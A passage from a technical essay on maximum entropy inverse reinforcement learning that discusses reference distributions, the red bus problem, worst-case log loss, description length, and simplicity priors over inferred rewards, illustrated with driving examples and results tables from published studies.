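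Ziebart and colleagues suggest regularising the weights when samples are small. Some penalties can set small weights to exactly zero, but the user has to add such a penalty and choose its strength.

Maximising entropy does not help the observer choose between lists of features either. Every extra feature is another constraint, so it can lower the maximum entropy but never raise it. An observer who picked the list with the highest entropy would therefore end up with no features. Picking the list that made the recorded trips most probable would give the observer no reason to leave any feature out, because an extra feature never makes the best fit worse. The method compares policies that satisfy the same constraints and has no rule for deciding how many constraints to impose.

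### Two names for the same road

A preference for simple explanations should not depend on how many names the observer gives to one action. If a driver can take a left-hand or a right-hand road and the reward is zero for both, the policy gives each a probability of 1/2. If the observer then starts recording which of two lanes the driver uses on the right-hand road, there are three actions, and the policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The probability of taking the right-hand road has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although neither the roads nor the driver has changed.

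The inferred reward changes too. If the driver takes each road half the time, he takes the right-hand road less often than the model predicts for a road with two lanes. The observer with the better camera therefore infers a reward weight of −log 2, or about −0.69, for that road, so an indifferent driver appears to dislike it. With enough data, a simplicity prior over rewards would not prevent this error, because the inference would still use the same model of how the driver chooses.

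The effect multiplies over a trip. If the right-hand road has ten stretches and the observer records which of two lanes the driver uses on each, there are 1,024 ways to take it and only one way to take the other road. With zero reward, the policy takes the right-hand road with probability 0.999.

Economists and psychologists know a version of this as the red bus and blue bus problem, in which a model wrongly predicts that painting half the buses a different colour will make more people travel by bus. It arises whenever choice probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of separate scores, because the ratio of two options' probabilities then doesn't depend on how similar they are to the other options. This property follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

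The same problem appears in current language technology. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, studied models that pick one option from a list supplied by the user. Suppose the correct option has score z*, a wrong option has score z, and the user adds m exact copies of the wrong one. The probability of the correct option is then

exp(z*) / ( exp(z*) + (m + 1) exp(z) + the exponentials of the other scores )

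This falls towards zero as m grows. In one of the researchers' examples, a bank customer asks about the interest rate on a credit card, and the model gives the correct topic a probability of 0.91. After they added five rewordings of an unrelated option about finding a cash machine, the probability fell to 0.17. The formula caused only part of the drop, because this model processes all the options together and the rewordings also changed the scores.

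For another model in the study, which scored each option separately, Ahmmed and Tuhin subtracted the logarithm of each option's effective number of near-copies from its score. Accuracy rose from 63 to 87 percent when the list contained three added rewordings, and from 57 to 74 percent when it contained five. They prove that the correction restores the original probabilities when the copies are exact.

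### The reference distribution

The red bus problem shows that "most random" has no meaning until someone decides which distribution counts as completely random. This is the reference distribution. In the standard method it gives every available action the same probability. For a distribution p over n outcomes,

H(p) = log n − D(p ‖ uniform)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Maximising entropy is therefore the same as staying as close as possible to the uniform distribution, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out.

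Any other distribution q can take its place. Minimising D(p ‖ q) subject to the same feature totals gives, for a single choice,

p(x) = q(x) exp( w · φ(x) ) / Z

If q gives the left-hand road 1/2 and each lane of the right-hand road 1/4, a reward of zero makes the driver equally likely to take either road, so the weight inferred from an indifferent driver is again zero. Ahmmed and Tuhin's correction works the same way, because subtracting log c from an option's score is equivalent to dividing its share of q by c.

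Grünwald illustrates the general problem with an example in which two people know only that a quantity is 1, 2 or 3. Mr X distinguishes all three values and gives the value 1 a probability of 1/3. Mrs Y can only tell whether the value is 1, so she gives it a probability of 1/2. They disagree only because each treats their own list of outcomes as uniform. If Mrs Y counts "2 or 3" as two outcomes when measuring entropy, she also gets 1/3. Grünwald proves that two people will always agree on the quantities both can describe if they use compatible reference measures.

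Some problems have a natural list of outcomes. A die's symmetry, for example, is a good reason to count its six faces equally. A road network has no such symmetry, because a mapmaker can always divide a road into more lanes or segments. Grünwald's partial remedy is to make the reference distribution uniform over the values of the recorded features instead of over the outcomes. If travel time in minutes is the only feature, all 30-minute routes together get one share of the reference distribution, however finely the mapmaker divides them.

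This gives stable answers to questions whose answers follow from the features, such as whether a trip took less than 25 minutes. It does not help determine whether the driver passed the sea if only some 30-minute routes pass it. Grünwald considers any specific answer in such cases basically arbitrary and recommends not using maximum entropy at all. Only averages that the recorded feature averages determine are guaranteed to be correct under every reference. For the commuter, these include the average driving time and anything proportional to it, but not the share of trips on the motorway.

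Abdeslam Boularias and co-workers introduced relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2011. The user chooses a baseline policy as the reference, and the method departs from it only as far as necessary to match the demonstrator's features. Snoswell and colleagues show that this method and the 2008 maximum entropy method have the same mathematical form and differ only in the reference distribution.

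The choice of reference also explains why two models gave different probabilities for the map with three equally good routes. The trajectory model gives each route 1/3 because its reference is uniform over routes. The action-by-action model gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 because its baseline policy is uniform over the actions at each junction. The models differ in what they assume a driver without preferences would do, and neither set of probabilities is simpler than the other.

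A baseline can also include knowledge about behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* (2017) uses a benchmark distribution for customers' actions each day. This distribution has discrete and continuous parts, so it can assign positive probability to a particular value, such as buying nothing, and spread the rest over a range of amounts.

When engineers train a language model to earn a higher reward, the model's initial policy commonly plays the role of the reference. They reward good answers but subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy π₀. The best policy for an answer y to a given prompt is then

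π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( r(y) / β )

*Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (2018) describes maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as following the same principle with a uniform distribution as the reference. A uniform reference would be a strange choice for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes with) allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and almost all of them are meaningless. An initial policy gives the meaningless ones very little probability.

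The initial policy also changes which reward an observer would infer. Suppose a trained model answers "yes" with probability 0.73 and "no" with probability 0.27. If its initial policy gave each answer 0.5, the reward for "yes" must be higher than the reward for "no" by β. If its initial policy already gave "yes" 0.73, the two rewards are equal.

Staying close to an initial policy has little to do with having a short description. When the reward is zero, the selected policy is an exact copy of the initial model. If that model has a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, writing it out takes 16 billion bits. The copy adds no information relative to the initial model, but a policy that chooses every token at random has a far shorter description.

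### How people treat similar options

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a uniform reference describes people by asking them to choose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. In one version, the good options were a path to the left of the obstacle and its mirror image on the right. People chose the left path 47.5 percent of the time. Another version added two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns.

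The standard model, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward, treats these as four separate options. Given the choices in the first version, it predicts that 23 percent of people will go left, but 41 percent did. The paper's model, LESS, predicts 47.5 percent, the same as before the extra paths appeared.

The observed share differed significantly from the standard prediction but not from the LESS prediction. This is reasonable evidence that people group similar paths together. However, only 37 people saw the version with extra paths, so a share somewhat below 47.5 percent would also fit the data. Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the three paths on the right to the other two.

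LESS divides each path's exponential by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(τ) ∝ exp( r(τ) ) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

Here r(τ) is the path's total reward, s(τ, τ′) is the similarity between the features of τ and τ′, and the sum runs over all available paths τ′, including τ. For a continuous range of paths, an integral replaces the sum. If three paths have identical features and resemble no others, each counts as a third of an option. When similarity is all or nothing, this gives the same result as Grünwald's uniform reference over feature values. LESS extends the idea to paths that are only somewhat alike, using a similarity that decreases as their features move apart.

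Bobu and colleagues explain that the crowding also affects what an observer learns from a demonstration. An observer using the standard model learns too little from a path with many similar alternatives, because each high-reward alternative lowers the probability of the path the person took. The observer learns too much from a path with few similar alternatives.

In a simulation with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, the observer identified the true reward more reliably when it assumed the model that had generated the demonstrations, whichever model that was. LESS is therefore better only for demonstrators who group similar options.

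The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A robot cannot list every possible path, so it compares the demonstrated path with a random sample of alternatives. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, the rewards that LESS inferred from one person's demonstration varied less between samples than the standard model's did when each sample contained 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or 1,000 paths, the difference was not significant. When the researchers pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, LESS was less consistent than the standard model. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so these tests measure consistency, not accuracy.

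LESS is a claim about which options people regard as separate. Its correction for a path depends on how many similar paths are available, so a path with a complicated reward gets the same correction as one with a simple reward if both have equally many similar paths.

### The smallest worst-case loss

Maximum entropy does have a guarantee about prediction. When a forecaster knows only certain averages, forecasting the maximum entropy distribution minimizes the worst-case expected log loss (the logarithmic penalty from the earlier forecasting game). *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a short proof.

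Write the maximum entropy forecast as p*(x) = exp( w · φ(x) ) / Z, and let P be any distribution whose feature averages equal the known averages μ̂. The expected loss of p* when outcomes follow P is

E[ −log p*(x) ] = log Z − w · μ̂

The right-hand side does not depend on P, so the forecaster's expected loss equals the entropy of p* whichever permitted distribution is the true one. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss when outcomes follow p*. Since p* is itself a permitted distribution, the other forecast's worst case is worse.

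Ziebart and colleagues' Theorem 3 extends this result to decisions made over time. The forecaster predicts each action using only the states and actions so far, and the states follow known transition probabilities. In the formula for the expected loss, the average soft value of the starting state replaces log Z. Ziebart and colleagues point out that methods that maximise the conditional or joint entropy and then average over future states lack this guarantee. In his thesis, Ziebart uses this minimum worst-case loss to justify making the policy as uncertain as possible, and this justification does not require the demonstrator or the reward to be simple.

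If we know only how many times the walker goes left, the safest forecast is a coin toss at each step. Someone who suspects a simple rule might instead put 90 percent of the probability on alternating between left and right and spread the remaining 10 percent evenly over all sequences.

| Forecast | Loss if the walker alternates, 8 steps | Loss for any other sequence, 8 steps | Loss if the walker alternates, 80 steps | Loss for any other sequence, 80 steps |
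|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 8 bits | 8 bits | 80 bits | 80 bits |
| 90% alternation, 10% coin toss | 0.15 bits | 11.3 bits | 0.15 bits | 83.3 bits |
| Certain alternation | 0 bits | infinite | 0 bits | infinite |

The second forecaster risks 3.3 extra bits for the chance to save almost 8. Over 80 steps, the risk is still 3.3 bits, but the possible saving is almost 80. A simplicity prior is attractive in practice because the loss from being wrong is small and fixed, while the gain grows as a pattern continues. Maximum entropy doesn't make this trade because it is designed only to limit the worst-case loss.

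The guarantee also assumes that the feature averages and transition probabilities are correct, and it applies only to log loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that other penalties require other definitions of entropy, which lead to different forecasts. They take no position on whether people should reason this way, noting that planning for the worst case has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with the rules for updating probabilities on new evidence.

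Treating the result as a forecast also explains the two-lane example. If the penalty depends on naming the exact lane, the safest forecast gives each of the three actions a probability of 1/3, so the right-hand road gets 2/3. If it depends only on naming the road, the safest forecast gives each road 1/2. Both forecasts are correct, but for different problems. Grünwald concludes that a maximum entropy distribution is best understood as a strategy for a particular prediction game, and only sometimes as a good guess about the world. An observer would be wrong to read the 2/3 as the driver's preference for the right-hand road, because it comes from choosing the safest forecast of the lane.

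### What minimum description length adds

Log loss is directly connected to description length, because a forecast that gives outcome x a probability q(x) corresponds to a code that describes x in about −log₂ q(x) bits. A forecast with a small worst-case loss therefore gives a code with a small worst-case expected length. Grünwald's remark that maximum entropy can be interpreted as a form of minimum description length rests on this connection.

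It covers only the description of the data, given a fixed list of features. The simplest version of minimum description length, called the two-part code, picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. When the method fits its reward weights, it makes the second term as small as possible and ignores the first. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the first term a complexity penalty, since parameters that take more bits to describe are worth having only if they shorten the description of the data by more.

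The driver and the letterbox show the difference. In this table, writing down a weight takes 8 bits, and recording the trips without using a weight takes one bit per trip.

| Trips | Trips past the letterbox | Bits without a weight | Bits with a weight | Shorter description | Maximum entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 100 | 8 + 99.3 = 107.3 | without | 0.20 |
| 100 | 67 | 100 | 8 + 91.5 = 99.5 | with | 0.71 |
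| 10,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 8 + 9,927.7 = 9,935.7 | with | 0.20 |

With 55 trips out of 100, the weight saves less than one bit but takes eight bits to encode, so the two-part code leaves it out. With 5,500 trips out of 10,000, the same weight saves 72 bits, so the two-part code includes it. The maximum entropy method returns a weight of 0.20 in both cases.

The eight bits are a choice, since a user has to round each weight to some precision before describing it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that this precision affects the trade-off. More elaborate versions of minimum description length measure how many distinguishable patterns a family of hypotheses can fit and penalize the family for that flexibility, instead of describing each weight separately.

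This measure of flexibility is also a reason to be careful with the argument that the method needs only one number per feature. Grünwald's tutorial describes an experiment by In Jae Myung and co-workers with two formulas relating perceived brightness to light intensity. Stevens's formula is y = axᵇ and Fechner's is y = a log(x + b), so each has two adjustable parameters. The researchers generated samples of four data points from Fechner's formula, with some noise, and fitted both formulas to them. Stevens's formula fitted better in 67 percent of the samples because it can fit more patterns with the same number of parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of simplicity.

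Grünwald defends minimum description length as a strategy for small samples. It allows more complicated hypotheses as the data accumulate, and it does not require believing that the world is simple. He also criticises choosing a code only because it looks reasonable, since almost any hypothesis has a short description under some code.

The definitions of the features can take many more bits to describe than the weights. "Minutes of driving" is a short definition, but a feature could also be the 2.4-million-bit table with an unrelated number for each road segment in Pittsburgh. The maximum entropy method gives either feature a single weight. In a two-part code that spelled out the definitions, the table would be worth including only if it shortened the record of trips by more than 2.4 million bits.

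## Adding a simplicity prior on purpose

A user who wants simple rewards can add a term to the objective that favours them, without changing how the method models behaviour. The user has to decide what that term should keep simple.

### A separate term on the reward

The maximum causal entropy method fits a reward function r by maximising L(r), the average log probability of the demonstrator's actions on a trip. Suppose the user also has a prior P(r). With N demonstrated trips, Bayes' rule makes the most probable reward the one that maximises

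N L(r) + log P(r)

Statisticians call this reward the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The first part grows with the number of trips and the second does not, so the data gradually outweigh the prior. But among rewards that produce the same policy, only the prior affects the choice, however many trips the observer records.

Choi and Kim showed in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several earlier methods fit this template. The 2008 maximum entropy method has a uniform prior, so log P(r) is constant and has no effect. Maximum margin planning, the baseline in the taxi and helicopter experiments, has a Gaussian prior if you leave out its loss function.

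For the causal method, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wrote the entropy and the preference over rewards as separate terms. They used costs, which are negative rewards. In terms of rewards, their method maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over the demonstrations − max over π of ( H(π) + E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] under π ) − ψ(r)

The causal entropy H depends only on the policy, and the regulariser ψ depends only on the reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still writes the objective this way. Plain maximum causal entropy keeps ψ constant. Ho and Ermon prove that if the reward can also take any value for each state and action, the learned policy visits each state, and takes each action there, exactly as often as the demonstrator.

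A constant ψ treats every individual reward equally, which favors complicated rewards as a group because there are far more of them. With eight bits for each of 300,000 road segments, there are 2 to the power of 2.4 million possible reward tables, and only 256 give every segment the same value. A uniform prior therefore puts almost all its probability on irregular tables.

The regulariser can also be a strict rule. Setting ψ to zero for rewards that are linear in a list of features, and to infinity for all others, gives ordinary feature matching. Anyone who chooses 22 features has thus chosen a prior that rules out every reward that is not a linear combination of them. Ho and Ermon warn that imitation fails if none of the permitted rewards explains the expert's behaviour well.

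Not every ψ expresses a preference for simplicity. Ho and Ermon chose the ψ in their own imitation algorithm to produce good imitation. It makes the learner minimise the difference between its state-action frequencies and the expert's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### Penalising the weights

The most common simplicity term subtracts a multiple of each weight's absolute value. Suppose the walker from the alternation example changes direction at six of seven opportunities. Without a penalty, the model changes direction with probability 6/7, and the weight is log 6, or 1.79. Subtracting |w| from the total log probability gives

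6w − 7 log(1 + exp(w)) − |w|

For positive w, this is highest when 6 − 7p = 1, where p is the probability of a change. So p is 5/7 and the weight w is log(5/2), or about 0.92. The expected number of changes under the model is now five, compared with the six the walker made.

A penalty of 1 therefore allowed a mismatch of 1. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, prove that in general, for ordinary maximum entropy, penalising each weight by β|w| is the same as maximising entropy while requiring each feature to match only within β. It is also the same as taking the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−β|w|). Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2010 that an earlier version of this analysis, Dudík and Schapire's *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, extends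 to causal entropy.

The tolerance cures two problems from earlier sections. If the walker changes direction all seven times, the weight no longer grows forever but stops at 1.79. The tolerance also removes irrelevant features. For n features with values between 0 and 1 and m samples, Dudík and colleagues show that a tolerance of

β = √( ln(2n/δ) / (2m) )

covers the sampling error in all the averages at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 20 features, 100 trips and δ at 5 percent, β is 0.18. A driver who is indifferent to 20 letterboxes therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of receiving 20 weights of exactly zero, whereas the plain method gives about 18 non-zero ones. The price is that a driver who really does prefer to pass a letterbox, and does so on 60 trips out of 100, also gets a zero. With 10,000 trips the tolerance falls to 0.018, and the preference shows up.

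A squared penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Subtracting w²/2 lowers the walker's weight from 1.79 to 0.95. For a driver who passes the letterbox on 55 trips out of 100, it lowers the weight only from 0.20 to 0.19, so the letterbox stays in the reward. The zeros under a Laplace prior depend on reporting the single most probable weight. The prior gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero, so averaging over the posterior would keep all 20 letterboxes.

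The result depends on the units of each feature, just as description length depends on the choice of language. The driver who chose a five-minute detour on 2 trips out of 10 had an unpenalised weight of −0.28 per minute. A penalty of 1 allows the model's expected total time to differ from the recorded total by up to one unit. If the observer measures time in seconds, the weight is still −0.28 per minute, and if in minutes, it becomes −0.25 per minute. If the observer measures in hours, the weight is zero, as if the driver did not care about time, because even a model with no preference misses the total by only 15 minutes, which is less than one unit.

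Dudík and colleagues recommend making each tolerance proportional to the feature's standard deviation in the sample, which removes the effect of units. Taken literally, this rule fails for a driver who always takes the detour, because the standard deviation and the tolerance are both zero and the weight again grows without limit. Their proof supports adding a small amount to the measured variance, which avoids the problem.

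This kind of penalty leaves few nonzero weights and keeps them small, regardless of what the features mean. It suits a driver who cares about a few things, but it misdescribes one who cares slightly about many. If the penalty is too strong, the model predicts held-out trips less accurately than it would with a weaker penalty.

### Priors over whole reward functions

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir placed a prior on the reward of each state and kept the whole posterior distribution instead of choosing a single reward function. In their model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ*), where Q* is the value of taking that action and then acting optimally, and α represents confidence in the demonstrator. The prior covers only the reward, so the observer has to supply the model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

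Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible rewards. For planning tasks with a few goals, they suggest a Beta distribution that peaks at the low and high ends of the range. For adventure games, where an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, they use the Ising model from the physics of magnets to link the rewards of neighbouring states. For example, once the agent has the treasure, states that differ only in whether the door is locked should have similar rewards. A Laplace prior treats a reward function as simple if few states matter, while the Ising prior treats it as simple if similar states have similar rewards.

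A Bayesian method need not prefer simplicity at all. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a uniform prior throughout.

Ng and Russell's method from 2000 does have such a preference, because it penalizes large rewards. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the version that starts from the expert's complete policy gives the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, provided that the policy is optimal. Choi and Kim assign a uniform prior to the version that learns from sampled trajectories.

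The two-town example shows what a Laplace prior does to rewards that fit equally well. The driver chooses "go to B" with probability 0.73 from either town, and all of these rewards reproduce that.

| Reward | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|
| 1 for choosing "go to B" | 2.00 |
| 1.11 for each step spent in B | 2.22 |
| Log of the policy | 3.25 |
| For choosing "go to B", shaped with a potential of 10 | 20.00 |
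| −0.53 for staying in A, +0.53 for staying in B | 1.05 |

With enough data, a Laplace prior on the four numbers selects the last reward, which has the smallest possible sum. When half of all attempts to leave A fail, this reward predicts "go to B" with probability 0.71 from A and 0.78 from B. The prior usefully excludes the shaped reward, which predicted 0.98 and 0.09. But if the driver simply likes choosing "go to B", the correct probability is 0.73 from both towns, and more trips on the reliable road would not correct the error.

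Choi and Kim measured the benefit of a correct prior using a grid of 24 by 24 squares. They divided the grid into 36 regions, drew a weight for each region from a Gaussian centred on zero, and gave each method ten trajectories of 50 steps.

| Method | Distance from true weights | Value lost by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, uniform prior | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum entropy likelihood, true Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.19 |
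| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |

The Gaussian prior brought the weights about seven times closer to the true weights, but the loss in value fell by less than half. Maximum margin planning came almost as close and still produced a very poor policy. The true weights were small, so any method that shrinks its weights towards zero will score well on distance. The loss in value is better evidence, and it shows a modest gain in a test where the prior was exactly right.

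A user who wants one reward must also decide how to extract it from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. Choi and Kim object that this average includes many rewards that contradict the demonstrations. Their example has five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns to the left end. The demonstrator always tries to move right. Even with priors centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior average chooses the return action in the leftmost state. The optimal policy for the MAP reward matches the demonstrator's.

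Both results are correct. The average reward is a sensible choice when the demonstrator may well have made mistakes, but a poor one when the observer trusts every recorded action. The observer can catch this failure by checking whether the reported reward reproduces the demonstrations. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is also computationally demanding, and Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

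### Fewest changes and fewest features

Shehab and colleagues study agents whose goals change over time, such as one that explores, becomes thirsty, looks for water and then goes home. Among the rewards that explain an agent's policy, they choose the one that changes least often.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It uses binary search to find the longest final stretch that an unchanging reward can explain, solving a set of linear equations to check each candidate start. It then fixes the soft values at the start of that stretch and repeats the search on the steps before it.

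Taking the longest stretch each time gives the smallest possible number of switches, because whether one reward can explain a stretch does not depend on the soft values that follow it. If those values change by some function of the state, the reward can compensate if that function is used as a potential at every step of the stretch. The published proof changes the reward only at the last step, which would itself count as a switch. Changing it at every step in this way fixes the proof.

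With a limited sample, the algorithm can only estimate the policy roughly, so it accepts any reward that fits within the estimated error. The test used a five-by-five grid over 50 steps, with ten random reward functions that each switched five times. The agreement score in the table is 1 when the stretches are exactly right and averages 0 for random guesses.

| Trajectories | Average number of switches found | Agreement with true stretches |
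|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The algorithm never found too many switches, which is how a simplicity prior should behave when evidence is limited. But it needs an enormous amount of evidence. Someone who commutes 250 days a year would need 800 years to supply 200,000 trips, and the algorithm would still miss about four of the five changes. A reward with a few known features would have fewer unknowns. If the agent's wishes drift gradually, the algorithm has to represent the drift as a series of jumps, and the number of jumps will keep rising with more data.

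The second prior in the paper limits the number of features when the features are unknown. The rewards form a matrix with one column for each step. If every column is a mixture of the same two features, the matrix has rank at most two. Finding the lowest rank is hard, so the researchers minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that makes the problem convex.

In this test, the agent's reward depended on a home square and a water square, with weights that drifted at random. Every method learned from the exact policy on an open grid. The researchers then measured how well each method predicted behaviour on a grid with added walls and on one with "sticky" squares, where each action has an 80 percent chance of failing to move the agent. Scores closer to zero are better.

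| Source of the prediction | Log-likelihood with walls | Log-likelihood with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Lowest-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Drifting weights (an earlier method) | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One unchanging reward (maximum entropy) | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Copy of the old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The lowest-rank reward did almost as well as the true one. The unchanging reward, which is the simplest over time, predicted worse than a copy of the old policy on both grids, even though that method had the correct features. Its simplicity assumption was too strong because the reward had to average over wishes that changed, and the resulting error hurt its predictions once the environment changed.

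Low rank keeps the number of features small but does not make each feature simple. Also, many different pairs of features span the same rewards, so the researchers had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

### Tasks written as rules

A prior based on description length needs a language for describing rewards, such as written rules. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) infer a task specification, the set of trajectories that count as success. A successful trajectory earns a fixed reward, and any other earns nothing.

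For each candidate specification, the method finds the policy with the highest causal entropy that succeeds as often as the demonstrator did. It then multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations under that policy by the specification's prior probability. Causal entropy affects only the likelihood, so any preference for short specifications has to come from the prior.

A rule such as "dry off before recharging" depends on the agent's history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a trajectory. The researchers use a binary decision diagram to merge histories whose differences don't affect success. The diagram's size grows only in proportion to the trajectory's length.

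The test used a grid of 64 squares on which the agent sometimes slipped to the left. The task was to reach a recharging square within ten steps, avoid lava, and, if the agent touched water, dry off before recharging. One of the six demonstrations failed because the agent kept slipping. The table shows how many bits each specification saves compared with assuming no task, converted from the reported log-likelihoods.

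| Specification | Bits saved | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid lava | −32 | 1,797 |
| Recharge | 7 | 1,628 |
| Recharge, and not while wet | 22 | 1,842 |
| All three rules | 39 | 577 |

The true task had the highest likelihood. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge that they largely ignored the prior, although they consider a good one essential to avoid overfitting. On these figures, the effect of a description-length prior would depend on how many bits each rule takes to write. If each rule takes 10 bits, the full task takes 30 bits to write and saves 39, so it scores better than every alternative. If each rule takes more than 13 bits, "no task" scores best.

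The result also depends on how a program searches. At 10 bits per rule, no single rule improves the fit enough to offset the bits it adds. A program that added one rule at a time and stopped when the total got worse would never reach the full task, even though its prior favours that task.

The prior does protect against a specification that lists the demonstrated trajectories. With four possible actions, recording six demonstrations of ten steps takes 120 bits. Including that list in the specification adds about as many bits as it can save, so it gains nothing.

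The answer again depends on the language. If we count rules, "avoid lava" is simpler than the full task, but if we count nodes in the diagram, the full task is simpler, because the diagram also describes how the rules interact with the grid. If the real rule is awkward to express in the chosen language, the inferred specification will tend to gain exceptions as demonstrations accumulate.

A simplicity prior cannot correct a poor likelihood. In another test, the researchers gave their causal model a single failed demonstration, and it made the true task more than three times as likely as the alternatives. An earlier model based on trajectory entropy ranked the true task last and "no task" first. "No task" also has the shortest description, so a simplicity prior would have strengthened the wrong conclusion.

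### Preferences that come from training

Fitting the reward with a neural network may introduce a preference for some rewards over others, even without an added term. Many parameter settings fit the demonstrations equally well, and the starting point and update rule affect which one training reaches. Gleave and Toyer describe versions of the method that learn rewards directly from pixels. Ho and Ermon note that flexible rewards like these are important for explaining complex behaviour but easily overfit a limited sample.

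In the two-town example, suppose the reward is a table of four numbers that all start at zero, and each update adds the observed visit frequencies minus the expected ones. These updates never add potential shaping, because the total effect of a potential depends only on the starting state, which the demonstrations and the model share. Training therefore ends at the reward with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit. That reward is −0.52 for staying in A, +0.52 for staying in B, and within 0.03 of zero for travelling. It is almost the same as the reward found with the Laplace prior, although the objective here contains no prior. If training starts from the shaped reward instead, the policy already matches the driver's, so the reward never changes.

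A network also multiplies parameters together, which changes the preference. Suppose a detour adds two minutes and one turn, and the driver takes it on 2 trips out of 10. Any weights that satisfy 2 × (minutes weight) + (turns weight) = −1.39 fit perfectly. The table compares ordinary weights with weights written as u² − v², a very small stand-in for a two-layer network, trained in tiny steps.

| Form of each weight | Starting values | Weight per minute | Weight per turn |
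|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −0.55 | −0.28 |
| u² − v² | u = v = 1 | −0.56 | −0.28 |
| u² − v² | u = v = 0.01 | −0.69 | −0.01 |

Small starting values produce a reward that practically ignores turns, much as an absolute-value penalty would. The weights in all three rows give the same prediction for the detour. For a new route that adds a turn but no time, the ordinary weights predict that the driver will take it on 43 percent of trips, while those in the last row predict 50 percent. The result also depends on units. If the observer recorded time in hours, training from small values would keep the turns and ignore the time.

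In these examples, training favours parameters that are easy to reach from the starting point. Whether the resulting reward has a short description depends on how the parameters encode it. For a large network, nobody can derive the preference from a formula like this, but one can check for it by training several networks with different designs and starting values and comparing their predictions for a changed environment. If the networks agree on the demonstrations but disagree about the new environment, training has determined something that the demonstrations did not. Agreement about the new environment is weaker evidence that the demonstrations determine the predictions, because the networks may share the same bias.

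## Checking the assumption about the demonstrator

A prior on rewards does not change the likelihood, which still assumes that the demonstrator follows the soft policy and so takes better actions exponentially more often. Only some uses of the method require the demonstrator to actually behave this way.

### A cautious forecast or a noisy chooser

Gleave and Toyer give two interpretations of the same equations. In the first, the soft policy is the forecast of the demonstrator's actions with the smallest worst-case log loss, and the weights are only the multipliers that make it match the feature totals. In the second, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, so the observer can treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The weights describe what the demonstrator wants only under the second interpretation.

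Predicting how long drivers will spend on the same roads next month doesn't require them to be noisy choosers. Neither does Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee, because an imitator that matches an incompetent driver's features does as well as that driver. But the assumption is needed to conclude that a driver dislikes each minute of driving by 0.28, or that a new road would make the driver better off. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly notes that when the demonstrator doesn't follow the assumed model, the model still implies a definite reward, but this need not be the demonstrator's own.

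Procrastination shows that a reward function can predict behaviour well and still misdescribe what a person wants. Suppose a parking fine starts at £1 and rises by £1 a day for ten days, and a driver who keeps putting off the paperwork pays £8 on average. If all ten days were equally likely, the average would be £5.50, so the method assigns the fine a positive weight of about +0.37 per pound. This weight gives a reasonable forecast of when the driver will pay the next fine, but as a description of what the driver wants, it means that the driver enjoys paying fines. Adding the number of days waited as a feature would not help, because it always rises together with the fine.

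### Choosing the best action for hidden reasons

Economists derive the same probabilities by assuming that the person never makes a mistake. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust explain, the driver receives Q(s, a) + ε(a) for each action and always takes the action with the highest total. The term ε(a) is a temporary influence, such as an errand on the way, that the driver knows about and the observer does not.

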